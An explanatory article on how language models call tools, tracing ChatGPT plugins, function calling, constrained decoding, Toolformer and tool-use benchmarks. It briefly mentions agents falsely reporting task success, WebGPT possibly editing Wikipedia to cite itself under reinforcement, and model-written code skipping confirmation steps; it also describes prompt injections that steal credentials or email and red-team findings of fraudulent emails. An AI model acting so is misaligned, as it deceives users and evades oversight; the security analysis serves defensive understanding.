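# Giving language models tools: plugins, function calling and tools that models write themselves

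## How a language model uses a tool

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Tool use, also called tool calling or function calling, lets a model do more than write, such as look up today's weather, query a database, send a message or run a program. A tool is any function, service or program that can be run at the model's request. Since 2023 the large AI companies have built tool use into their products, and some researchers argue that models should write their own tools instead of depending on ones people prepare.

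The announcement of an early product of this kind, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), contains the point on which everything else rests. A language model can only emit text, and even when that text contains useful instructions, some other process has to carry them out. That other process is the harness, the program around the model that shows it the tools, executes its calls and returns the results. (Some writers stretch the word. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, counts everything in the system except the model itself.)

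*How coding agents work*, by the programmer Simon Willison, describes tool use in its simplest form. The harness begins the prompt by telling the model that, to find out the weather, it should end its reply with get_weather and a city, between two markers. If the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model ends its reply with get_weather and San Francisco between the markers. The harness finds this request in the text, probably with a simple pattern search, runs the function, and starts a new prompt with the temperature added at the end.

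### One request from start to finish

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) made this a standard feature for developers. In one of its examples, the model converts the request "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday" into a call to a function with two arguments, a recipient and a message. The example stops there, but the companies' current documentation describes the remaining steps.

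The developer starts by writing a definition of the tool. In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Sends an email from the user's account.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   {"type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address"},
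      "body": {"type": "string", "description": "Text of the message"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The part under "parameters" is a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments and their types, written in JSON Schema. The last line turns on a mode that makes the model's calls follow the schema. This mode can ensure that the "to" field contains a string, but not that the string is Anya's address.

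And the user has only said "Anya". OpenAI's example passes over this, but a real harness has to get the address from somewhere. Suppose it also offers a tool called find_contact. The harness sends the model both definitions along with the user's request, and the model's first output is a call to find_contact with the name "Anya". The harness searches the address book and sends the result back. (If the user had started from Anya's contact page, the developer could have left the address out of the schema and filled it in by ordinary code. OpenAI recommends this for any argument the application already has.)

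Now the model writes a second call, here slightly simplified:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_2",
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "anya@example.com",
    "body": "Hi Anya, would you like to get coffee next Friday?"
  }
}
```

At this point no email has been sent. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own". The harness reads the name in the call and looks for a matching function. The sample code in OpenAI's guide does this in a few lines. It calls one function for get_weather and another for send_email, and raises an error for any other name. The harness can also pause to show the user the draft and ask for confirmation. In 2023 OpenAI advised developers to include this step before sending email, posting online or making a purchase. The function then contacts the mail service, which sends the message.

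The result is again text, perhaps only "status: sent", with the call's identifier attached so that the model can match the result to its request. The harness adds this to the conversation and sends everything to the model a third time. The model now writes an ordinary sentence saying that it has emailed Anya. Because this reply contains no further call, the harness shows it to the user and stops.

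That sentence is only as reliable as the text the tool returned. The email function in OpenAI's sample code is a stand-in that prints the address and message on the screen and returns the status "sent" without sending anything. A model given that result could reasonably report that the email was sent. It can't inspect the function because, as Anthropic explains, the model receives the schema and the result but never the code.

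### The agent loop

The email took three passes through the model, but the mechanism allows more. A harness that keeps going until the model stops issuing calls is running an agent loop. In Anthropic's version, the response includes a field giving the reason the model stopped. As long as that reason is "tool use", the harness runs the tools, appends the results and sends a new request. Programmers have mostly settled on calling a model in such a loop an agent. Willison (2025) had avoided the word for years and collected 211 competing definitions from Twitter users. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, he arrived at "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where the goal gives the loop a point at which to end.

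The loop lets a model recover from its own mistakes. Willison (2025), in *Large Language Models can run tools in your terminal with LLM 0.26*, gave a model access to a database of software projects and asked which had the most stars, the site's measure of popularity. The model guessed that the column was called "stars", and its query returned an error because no such column existed. Without being programmed to do so, the model then called a second tool that lists the database's structure, found the column's real name, "stargazers_count", and wrote a query that worked.

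A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to send the whole conversation again each time, including every earlier call and result. The conversation must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Tool definitions use up some of this space before any work starts. Willison counted 6,471 tokens of instructions for Anthropic's web search tool alone. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion. During long tasks the window fills up, and the harness has to summarise or drop older material. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted service for running agents keeps a complete log outside the window, so the harness can fetch earlier events again.

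This pattern appeared in research before it appeared in products. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web with a few text commands: search, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, scroll, go back and stop. The browsing program ignored any other output but still counted it towards the maximum number of actions. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) produced a similar loop without training the model for it. They gave Google's PaLM-540B one to six worked examples in which a written thought led to an action, which led to an observation, and the model continued in the same style. To answer questions using Wikipedia, it had three actions: search, lookup and finish.

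ReAct's gains on those questions were small. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several articles, the model got 27.4 percent right with the thoughts and 25.7 percent without them, while reasoning without tools reached 29.4 percent. On a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9 percent, against 56.3 percent for reasoning alone. The larger gains came in simulated environments such as the text game ALFWorld, but their cause is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, and finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. This criticism concerns why the prompts worked, and the loop itself remained in use. When OpenAI released function calling, Willison (2023) described the feature as in effect the ReAct pattern with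 models fine-tuned to carry it out.

### Borrowed authority

The email Anya receives comes from the user's address because the harness sent it with a credential the user had granted. The mail service checked only that credential, and the model has no mail account or password of its own. Access to a calendar, a company database or a code repository works the same way. What a model can do in these systems depends on whose credentials the harness holds and what those credentials permit.

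It also matters where the harness keeps credentials. In the first design of Anthropic's hosted service, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker who managed a prompt injection (outside text that the model treats as an instruction) only had to get Claude to read them. The attacker could then have used the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered issuing tokens with narrower permissions, but thought this meant assuming there were things Claude couldn't do with a limited token, an assumption that was getting riskier as the models improved. Instead, it moved the credentials out of Claude's reach. Those for most outside services are now in a vault, and when Claude calls a tool, a separate program fetches the right credential and makes the request without passing the credential to Claude.

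This protects the credential from theft. It does much less to prevent harmful calls made through the proxy, because the proxy adds the user's credential to a request whether or not the request is sensible.

### What a tool can reach

So a good deal depends on what each tool can do. The address book lookup reads information, while the email tool changes something. In *What is an agent?*, tidydesign points out that agents tend to alternate between the two kinds of tool, looking around, making a change, and then looking again to see what happened.

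The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard through which applications find and call tools, lets a tool's developer mark whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. The send_email tool is not read-only, and it does deal with the outside world. It isn't destructive, since it adds a message and deletes nothing, but repeating a call is unsafe because Anya would get two invitations. A tool without any marks counts as the worst case on all four. The protocol's maintainers insist that the marks are hints, since a dishonest developer can label a tool read-only and have it delete files.

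Letting a model only read is safer than letting it also change things, and early designs relied on this. Nakano and colleagues judged the risk of side effects from WebGPT to be very low because the model could only send search queries and follow existing links. They noted that with access to web forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reference for its own answer, and that training would probably have reinforced this behavior once it occurred. OpenAI restricted the first ChatGPT browser to the type of web request that fetches pages, and said that this reduced some risks without removing them. A page can still contain a prompt injection. The Model Context Protocol maintainers treat risk as a property of the whole session, because a tool that searches the user's mail may be harmless alone but dangerous alongside one that can send the results to a stranger.

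The distinction between tools that read and tools that write gets harder to apply as tools get more general. The send_email function does one thing, but OpenAI's guide also shows a tool named code_exec whose entire description is "Executes arbitrary Python code". Coding agents usually have a shell, which runs any command a person could type into a terminal. Willison calls such tools the most powerful that these agents have. Whether a shell reads or writes depends on the command, which the model writes after the developer has labelled the tool.

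For general tools, the limits have to come from the environment in which they run. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and resources code can reach. In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a Python interpreter in a sandbox with temporary disk space, caps on resources and no internet access. OpenAI admitted that blocking internet access made the interpreter less useful, but called it the right initial tradeoff. In that sandbox, the model could have drafted the note to Anya but not sent it.

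### Where tools come from

Willison's small command-line program LLM supports several ways of giving a model a tool. A developer can supply one: Willison passes in a four-line function that searches his blog, and the model can call it at once. AI companies also supply some ready-made tools. Anthropic publishes standard definitions for a shell and a text editor, and says that Claude uses them more reliably than home-made equivalents because it was trained on those exact definitions.

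A user can also install a tool written by somebody else, who may be a stranger. In LLM this takes one command, and the model can then use the tool's code to query a database or evaluate arithmetic. The user is trusting the tool's description and its publisher.

A model can also write its own tools. One of the plugins for LLM contains a JavaScript interpreter that keeps its state between calls, so the model can define a function in one step and reuse it later. A person chose the interpreter, but the model wrote the function, and nobody reads it before it runs unless the harness pauses to show it to someone. Code that the model writes can also bypass safeguards tied to particular tools. If the user had given the model a shell with internet access and the mail password instead of send_email, the model could have written a few lines of code to contact the mail server, and any confirmation step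 that the developer had attached to send_email would never have appeared.

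## ChatGPT plugins, from launch to replacement

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services from inside a conversation. Twelve companies built the first ones, including Expedia for travel, Instacart for groceries, OpenTable for restaurant bookings, and Zapier, which connects web applications to each other. OpenAI ran two more plugins itself, a web browser and a Python interpreter, and published the code for another that developers could run to search their organisation's documents.

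### How a plugin worked

A plugin needed an API, a set of web addresses to which other programs can send requests. A company with an existing web service could use the API it already ran, so most of the work was done. The developer then wrote two files. One described the API in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing a service's operations and the arguments and replies of each. The other, a short manifest, named the plugin and pointed to the OpenAPI description.

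OpenAI's example manifest is for a plugin that manages to-do lists. It contains two names and two descriptions, one of each for people and one of each for the model. People see "TODO Manager" and the line "Manages your TODOs!", while the model gets the name todo_manager and the description "An app for managing a user's TODOs". The remaining fields hold the address of the OpenAPI file, the sign-in method (none, in this example), a logo, a link to legal information and a contact address. The operations themselves are in the OpenAPI file, which for a simple to-do service might include these two:

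```yaml
paths:
  /todos:
    get:
      operationId: list_todos
      summary: Return all items on the list
    post:
      operationId: add_todo
      summary: Add an item to the list
      requestBody:
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
              properties:
                item: {type: string}
              required: [item]
```

"Get" and "post" are standard types of web request. A GET request normally fetches data and a POST request submits it, so the first operation reads the list and the second changes it.

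At the start of a conversation, the user chose which plugins to enable, and ChatGPT placed their documentation in the model's context. If the user then wrote "I need to buy stamps tomorrow", the model could match this to the description of add_todo and write a call with "buy stamps" as the item, even though the user hadn't mentioned the plugin. ChatGPT sent the request to the to-do service and passed the reply to the model, which generated a message confirming that the item was on the list. According to MIT Sloan's guide to the feature, ChatGPT automatically selected when to use an enabled plugin, and a session could include no more than three.

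These are the same steps as in the email to Anya, except that an outside developer ran the tool on their own server and wrote its description. The plugin had one description that went straight into the model's context and another that was shown to the user. The two agree in OpenAI's example, but the format didn't require them to. MIT Sloan advised readers to be careful when signing up for accounts with plugin makers, because OpenAI did not directly verify those services.

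### The launch safeguards

OpenAI limited the browser, the interpreter and the third-party plugins in different ways. The browser could only fetch pages, using GET requests. It searched through Microsoft's Bing, which filtered out some problematic content, and it ran separately from the rest of OpenAI's systems. It also showed the user which sites it had visited. Limiting a browser to GET requests does not stop it from sending information out, because the web address in a request can contain information that whoever runs the site can read.

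The model was much less restricted in the interpreter's offline sandbox, where it could run any Python it wrote, reuse earlier results throughout the conversation, and work on files the user uploaded.

Third-party plugins had neither limit. They could accept POST requests and change things on a live service, yet OpenAI called them "a safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world". The phrase comes directly after the explanation of why the interpreter had no internet access, and is best read as a comparison with an interpreter that had it. Code written by the model could then have sent any request to any address. Through a plugin, the model could only call operations that a company had chosen to describe, and the company's server could reject a bad request. Any damage was therefore mostly limited to what those operations could change, such as the entries in a to-do list.

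How much protection this gives depends on the plugin, though. Zapier is designed to reach other applications, including email. Users could also enable a plugin that read web pages alongside one that read their mail. Willison (2023) reported that in May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a prompt injection that used such a pair to steal private email.

OpenAI knew about this kind of problem before the launch because its red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had worked on plugins. They found that plugins without safeguards could perform sophisticated prompt injections, send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse the information that ChatGPT passed to them. OpenAI said it used these findings to restrict risky behavior and to make it clearer to users when a plugin was operating. The findings were also a reason for releasing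 plugins slowly, starting with a small number of developers and paying subscribers. The announcement gave no figures for how often the attacks worked, with or without the safeguards. Rehberger's demonstration two months later suggests that, for prompt injection at least, the safeguards were not enough.

### The dispute of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* argued against plugins soon after the launch. Until then, it argued, a person had to act on a chatbot's text before it could have any effect. GPT-4 could provide dangerous information, users knew tricks for getting past its refusals, and plugins would now let it act without a person's involvement. The newsletter cited an OpenAI cofounder's statement that the company would be much more cautious about POST requests. Third-party plugins were inconsistent with that statement, although the browser was not.

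This argument is right about the direction of the change, but it conflates what a model knows with what it can do. A model that can explain how to make a bomb doesn't become more dangerous because it can also book a restaurant table. The red teamers' fraudulent emails are better evidence for the Center's worry, because sending them takes access to a mail account but no special knowledge.

The Center also feared that less careful models would use the same connections, and gave as an example GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the forum 4chan. This was technically possible, because manifests and OpenAPI files are ordinary text that any harness can read. Programmers soon had ChatGPT plugins working with Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA, and OpenAI hoped that a common standard would emerge. A service can refuse requests from programs it doesn't recognise, but a plugin with no sign-in,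 like the to-do example, would accept them from anyone.

The Center's more general objection was that plugins directly contradicted "boxing", the proposal to keep advanced AI under control by restricting its output to written text. Some people who discussed the launch online replied that this restriction was already gone, because OpenAI sold access to its models through an API and any programmer could write a script that read the model's output and carried out the actions it named. They were right about that, since WebGPT and ReAct had worked this way before plugins existed, and OpenAI's announcement linked to developers who were trying similar ideas.

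Plugins could still have added risk. Most ChatGPT users can't write such a script, and OpenAI was now offering them the same thing ready-made, which could easily make them think somebody had checked it was safe. Developers also had more reason to build these connections once ChatGPT's users were potential customers.

Others objected that the comparison with the API ignored training. A programmer could only describe a tool in the prompt, and a model that misunderstood the description would keep making the same mistake, whereas OpenAI could change the model. Stephen Wolfram, whose company made one of the first plugins, wrote that ChatGPT had been trained when to call it, and OpenAI labelled the plugin version an experimental model that "knows when and how to use plugins". This is decent evidence that the training took place. It is harder to tell how much it helped, and users soon posted examples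 of the model using the Wolfram plugin badly. Programmers got something similar in June 2023, when OpenAI gave them models fine-tuned for function calling.

The newsletter's claim about competition is its least supported. About a week after the plugin announcement, Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, and through it to more than 5,000 applications. The Center thought OpenAI's decision had probably put pressure on Anthropic, but the only evidence it gave was the timing. A week is very little time to decide on and build such a product, so Anthropic may well have started earlier. Zapier was also one of OpenAI's launch partners and had already worked out how to connect its service to a language model. Competition could still have influenced both companies, but the episode doesn't establish that it did.

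Some people also defended plugins by arguing that if language models were going to fail in public, it was better for this to happen while they could do little damage and people could learn from the failures. Sceptics expected people to get used to the failures instead. Plugins never caught on, so they were a poor test of either view.

### Why plugins closed

By early June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly said plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them. The remark appeared in a blog post that its publisher later took down, but it matched Willison's experience. He used the browser and the interpreter every day but had not kept using any third-party plugin. He liked an explanation by Matt Rickard, who thought chat was the wrong interface because people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while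 people who don't know will find it hard to steer a model towards it.

That November, at its first developer conference, OpenAI presented GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT. ITPro's *OpenAI talks a big game with its GPT Store* reported that Altman promised users could build them in plain language, without coding. The store for sharing GPTs opened in January 2024, and OpenAI then phased out plugins. From 19 March 2024, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations that used them, and existing conversations could continue only until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum.

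In a statement quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI gave "the adoption of GPTs by both users and builders" as its reason for replacing plugins. It said there were a little more than 1,000 plugins and already hundreds of thousands of GPTs, and did not mention safety. These numbers count what people had made and don't show that people used outside services any more than before. A GPT could consist of a paragraph of instructions, while a plugin needed a working web service. Altman's remark from the previous year is probably the better explanation.

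Some plugin developers were unhappy, and Gizmodo quoted one who called plugins superior to GPTs. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quoted OpenAI's claim that GPTs had "full feature parity" with them. One thing did get lost, as Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, points out. Three plugins could work together in one conversation, whereas each GPT was separate from the others. (Timms co-founded a company that sells an email plugin for the current version of ChatGPT, so he has an interest in the subject.)

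### GPTs with actions

The 2023 plugin mechanism survived in a feature called actions, which lets a GPT call an outside API. According to a migration guide on the website AI Tools Compared, developers could leave their server unchanged and paste their existing OpenAPI file into the GPT's settings. The bigger change was in who assembled the tool. The companies that ran the services made the first plugins, but anyone building a GPT could attach any API they could describe and had permission to use.

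According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the builder of a GPT cannot read the conversations people have with it. But an action may send relevant parts of what the user types to an outside service, and OpenAI does not audit or control what the service does with them. If the builder also runs that service, the builder receives those parts. ChatGPT may ask the user for approval before it sends anything, depending on how the GPT is set up and what the action does.

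### Apps in ChatGPT

In 2025 OpenAI tried again with apps, which let companies such as Spotify and Booking offer parts of their service inside ChatGPT. An app can display a map or a set of cards in the conversation, which partly answers Rickard's complaint about chat. Apps use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, instead of OpenAI's own format. EMARKETER reported that users sign in to the outside account the first time they use an app, and can see what data ChatGPT will share with it. In December OpenAI opened an App Directory. The journalist Richard Lawler noted that it also gave the name "apps" to its "connectors", which fetched data from services such as Google Drive.

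The number of apps grew quickly, but there is little sign that their use did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) counted more than 300 in March and described a sluggish start. ChatGPT kept the apps out of sight, and the partner companies had limited what the apps could do. Modern Retail (2026) reported that by 1 May companies had added more than 500 in a single month. In the same article, Dimitri Ewald of Alpic, a firm that builds apps for ChatGPT and Claude, said that "adoption and conversion are pretty low" and that people didn't know the apps existed. Ewald was relying on conversations with his clients, but his firm sells apps, so he has no obvious reason to play down their success. Modern Retail found little other information about use.

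OpenAI built its own checkout into ChatGPT, but people looked up products there without buying them, according to a source cited by The Decoder. Purchases now go through the apps of partners such as Instacart and Expedia.

### Plugins again, with a different meaning

OpenAI brought back the word "plugin" in March 2026, at first for its coding agent Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex gets a plugin marketplace for Slack, Notion, Figma, and more* described the new plugins as packages of prepared workflows (called skills), app connections and settings for Model Context Protocol servers. On 9 July a Plugin Directory replaced the App Directory throughout ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. OpenAI now uses "app" for a connection between ChatGPT and a service, and "plugin" for a package of apps, skills or both for a particular kind of work. Unlike the 2023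 plugins, some of the new ones contain only instructions and don't connect to any service.

OpenAI is retiring GPTs. By August 2026, people with personal accounts could no longer create them, according to a post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Most Enterprise customers lost the option on 26 October. OpenAI has scheduled the retirement for 11 December 2026, or 11 February 2027 for certain government workspaces and customers with an approved deferral. According to Pickaxe, which sells a competing product, OpenAI's migration process turns a GPT's instructions into a skill and keeps the connected apps, but owners have to rebuild custom actions separately. If so, the OpenAPI route that began with the plugin manifest will end with GPTs.

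Users now have more control over what ChatGPT does through these connections. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* dates the main change to June 2026, when users could first choose whether an app asks for permission always, before any change, or only before important changes. Company administrators make this choice for their staff, and the default in company workspaces is to ask only before important changes. Under that setting, ChatGPT reads freely but asks before taking any action that could have a meaningful effect elsewhere, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. With the Apple Messages plugin for Macs, for example, ChatGPT by default asks the user to approve the text and recipients before it sends a message.

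Since September 2026, a company's administrators have been able to set up a plugin connection for a whole team, so that its members don't each have to connect their own account. A task then runs with the connected account's permissions, which may be wider than those of the person who wrote the task. OpenAI also reviews some plugins and marks them with a "Verified" badge. *Plugins in ChatGPT* lists the criteria as quality, reliability and usefulness, and warns organisations that the badge doesn't replace their own security review.

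Anyone with access to Plugin Creator can now have ChatGPT make a plugin by describing what it should do. OpenAI's example is a plugin that gathers progress reports from Slack and Linear, a project tracker, and drafts a weekly update. A plugin that stays on the user's computer installs automatically. In 2023, the twelve companies wrote their own plugins, and OpenAI chose which developers to let in. Now the model does much of the writing, and the user is the first person to check the result. OpenAI advises users to test any action that makes changes before sharing the plugin.

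## Function calling and how reliable it is

On 13 June 2023 OpenAI offered programmers who used its models through the API much the same mechanism as the plugins it had built for ChatGPT users. As with the email to Anya, the developer described the functions, and the model replied with either ordinary text or JSON arguments for one of them. OpenAI had fine-tuned (further trained) two models, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, to detect when a request needed a function and to fill in the arguments. A developer could also ask for a particular function.

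Sometimes there was no function to run. One of OpenAI's examples, extract_people_data, exists only so that the model will fill in its arguments with a list of the people mentioned in a Wikipedia article. The developer's program keeps the list.

Another example takes a place and a unit of temperature. Written out as a schema, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "parameters": {
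    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location", "unit"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

If the user asks about the weather in Boston, these arguments are valid:

```json
{"location": "Boston", "unit": "fahrenheit"}
```

These are not:

```json
{"location": "Boston", "unit": "kelvin", "day": "today"}
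```

Kelvin isn't one of the two permitted units, and the schema allows no field called "day". A program can find both mistakes by comparing the call with the schema. The same check would pass a call for Austin or one with a wrong address for Anya, because finding those mistakes requires comparing the call with what the user wanted.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

In 2023 OpenAI promised only that developers would get structured data "more reliably". Strict modes like the one in the email example promise that every call will fit the schema. The usual way to keep such a promise is constrained decoding, which *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) sets out step by step. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Before the next token is chosen, a separate program checks which tokens could continue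 the output without breaking the schema. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, and the choice is made from what remains:

```text
new probability of token j = m_j × p_j / (sum of m_k × p_k over all tokens k)

p_j = the model's probability for token j
m_j = 1 if token j keeps the output valid, 0 if it does not
```

Once the model has written "unit" and an opening quotation mark, it can choose only tokens that begin "celsius" or "fahrenheit", so it can't write "kelvin". The technique doesn't change the model itself. At "location", it permits nearly every token and does nothing to favour the right city.

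Two experiments show the difference between a valid call and a correct one. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) applied constrained decoding to Dream-Instruct, which fills in its text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Without constraints, the model sometimes wrote prose instead of a call, or "PerPage" where the schema had "perPage". With constraints, every call was valid, but the grader still rejected some because an argument had the wrong value or the model had left out an optional argument it could have inferred. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four families of models with and without constraints. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls, and the schema did not improve their correctness.

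Strict output formats may harm small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a model with fewer than three billion parameters may need to write out intermediate steps, but a rigid schema only lets it put them in fields meant for something else. The model can then give a wrong answer in a valid format. Letting it reason in free text first and constraining only the call should avoid much of this.

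### How models learn to call tools

Fitting in the right city, or making no call, is therefore a matter of what the model has learned. An early attempt to teach this without human labels came from Meta. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, took GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and had it insert calls into ordinary web text at places where a tool might help. The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. The researchers ran every call and then kept only those that passed this test:

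```text
keep the call if   L_without − L_with ≥ threshold

L_with    = loss on the following text, given the call and its result
L_without = the smaller of two losses on the same text:
            with no call, or with the call but no result
```

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the words that follow. For example, a sentence might report that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29 percent, passed a test. A calculator result of 0.29 just before "29 percent" makes that number much easier to predict, so the call stays. L_without includes its second part because the wording of a question can reveal the answer by itself, and the rule is meant to keep a call only when the tool's result helps.

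Only the next five tokens count, and earlier ones count more. With a threshold of 1, the result has to make those tokens about 2.7 times as probable, by weighted geometric mean. Few calls met this threshold, which left 60,974 texts with Wikipedia searches but only 994 with calculations. Doubling the threshold left 138 texts with calculations.

Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the texts with the remaining calls. On three tests of completing factual statements, the resulting model, Toolformer, beat the best version without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large. Some of this gain came from the strength of the question-answering tool, which was another language model trained to answer such questions. Toolformer used it in 98.1 percent of cases.

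Toolformer made at most one call per input in these tests, a limit meant to stop it from calling tools endlessly. Its training method also suits only tools that look things up, because it keeps a call only if the result helps the model predict the text that follows. The message "status: sent" doesn't help predict the next words of a web page, so the model wouldn't learn to send email this way.

Reinforcement learning handles such actions better. The model works through a whole task with tools, a grader scores the outcome, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The AI companies use this method widely but publish little about the tasks or tools. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI has talked about training its models to use apply_patch, the editing tool of its Codex agent. Since the reward depends on the outcome, a slightly wrong call does not lower the reward if the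 harness repairs the call and the task succeeds.

### The editing tool that newer models handled worse

That may have had an odd effect. In July 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, described a problem with Pi, a coding agent that works with models from several companies. Pi's editing tool takes a file path and a list of edits, each with exactly two fields, oldText and newText. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added another:

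```json
{"oldText": "...", "newText": "...", "requireUnique": true}
```

Pi has no such field, so it rejected the call and asked the model to try again. In other calls, the extra field was `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes` or `cost`. The replacement text was correct to the byte in the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected. Older Claude models didn't make this mistake.

Ronacher couldn't reproduce the problem with a fresh request to edit a file. He needed transcripts from another user, and when he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 got about 20 percent of its calls wrong. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the error rate, and strict mode eliminated the errors.

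He bases his explanation on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its editing tool is flatter than Pi's, with a path, an old string, a new string and an optional flag called replace_all. Its harness also accepts several names for the same field, repairs broken characters and silently drops fields it doesn't recognise. If Anthropic trains its models in Claude Code or something close to it, a call with an invented field would still complete the edit and earn the reward. The model may also have learned that an edit can take one optional extra field. Pi's tool has no such field, so the model makes up a new name for one each time.

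This explanation fits both the variety of the names and where they appear. The extra field comes right after a long piece of replacement text, when the model must either close the object or add a comma. But Ronacher offers the explanation as a hypothesis. Claude Code's source isn't public, so he worked from its compressed code, and he has no direct knowledge of Anthropic's training. It is also unclear why removing earlier reasoning should help so much. The Codex models he tried (all except 5.6) had no such trouble, even though OpenAI also trains for its own editing tool. So training on a company's own tool is probably not enough to cause the problem, and the forgiving harness may matter more.

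OpenAI had warned developers in July 2023 that a new model could improve on most measures but get worse on some tasks, so it let them stay on an older version. Pi's developers could also turn on strict mode, though Anthropic limits how complex tool definitions can be in that mode. Willison wondered whether a harness like Pi now needs several editing tools, so that each model can use the one it handles best.

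### Measuring tool use

Pi's trouble was easy to detect, but other mistakes produce a valid call. The model can choose the wrong tool, give the right tool a wrong argument, or call a tool when it should have answered directly. It can also tell the user that a task is finished when it isn't.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of individual calls. Each task gives the model a request and some function definitions. The grader splits the model's reply into a function name and arguments and compares them with a reference answer. It doesn't have to run the functions, so the method works for thousands of them. In some tasks none of the functions is suitable, and the model should call nothing. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) describes other BFCL tasks that require two or more independent calls, and a "live"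 group drawn from real users' requests. Longer tasks run against a simulated system, and the grader checks the system's final state. Patil and colleagues found that the leading models were excellent at single calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks.

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) counts the errors made by three models, each fine-tuned on a different set of artificial examples. The models made calls for 17, 11 and 6 of the 240 requests that needed none. One model, asked to find out about traffic laws in Texas, called lawsuit_search, apparently because the name was close enough. On 200 harder tasks that needed several calls, at most 2 percent of the replies were unreadable, but 5.5 to 36 percent had the wrong number of calls. Another 7 to 10 percent had the right number of calls but a mistake in one of them, usually in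 an argument and less often in the function's name. Producing readable output therefore seems easier than making the right calls, though these were research models and the best commercial ones probably make fewer mistakes.

Unlike tests that end with the function call, the τ-bench family, which began in 2024, can catch an agent that falsely reports success. In *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a language model plays a customer with a specific request, and the agent has to talk to the customer, follow the company's policy and use its tools. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the company's database with what it should contain, so an agent fails if it tells the customer it changed the flight but never did.

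Barres, who helped develop the later versions, dates τ²-bench to June 2025 and τ³-bench to March 2026. In τ²-bench the customer also has tools, for example when the agent has to guide someone through fixing a phone. τ³-bench added tasks in which the agent must search documents, and corrections to older tasks.

Scores vary widely between subjects, so no single percentage can describe how reliably models use tools. On the τ²-bench telecom tasks, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 percent and GPT-5.4 at 98.9 percent, which leaves little room for improvement. On the newer banking tasks, where the agent has to find the rules before it can apply them, Artificial Analysis lists the latest leaders as Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3 percent, Grok 4.6 at 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5.

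### When the grader is wrong

The graders make mistakes too. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review complete records of agents at work. The experts disagreed with the official grade on 40 of 200 BFCL tasks (20 percent) and on 11 of 112 τ²-bench tasks (9.8 percent). Some BFCL failures were caused by punctuation, or by differences in the simulated system unrelated to the request. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader required $1,628, which included flights the customer had just cancelled.

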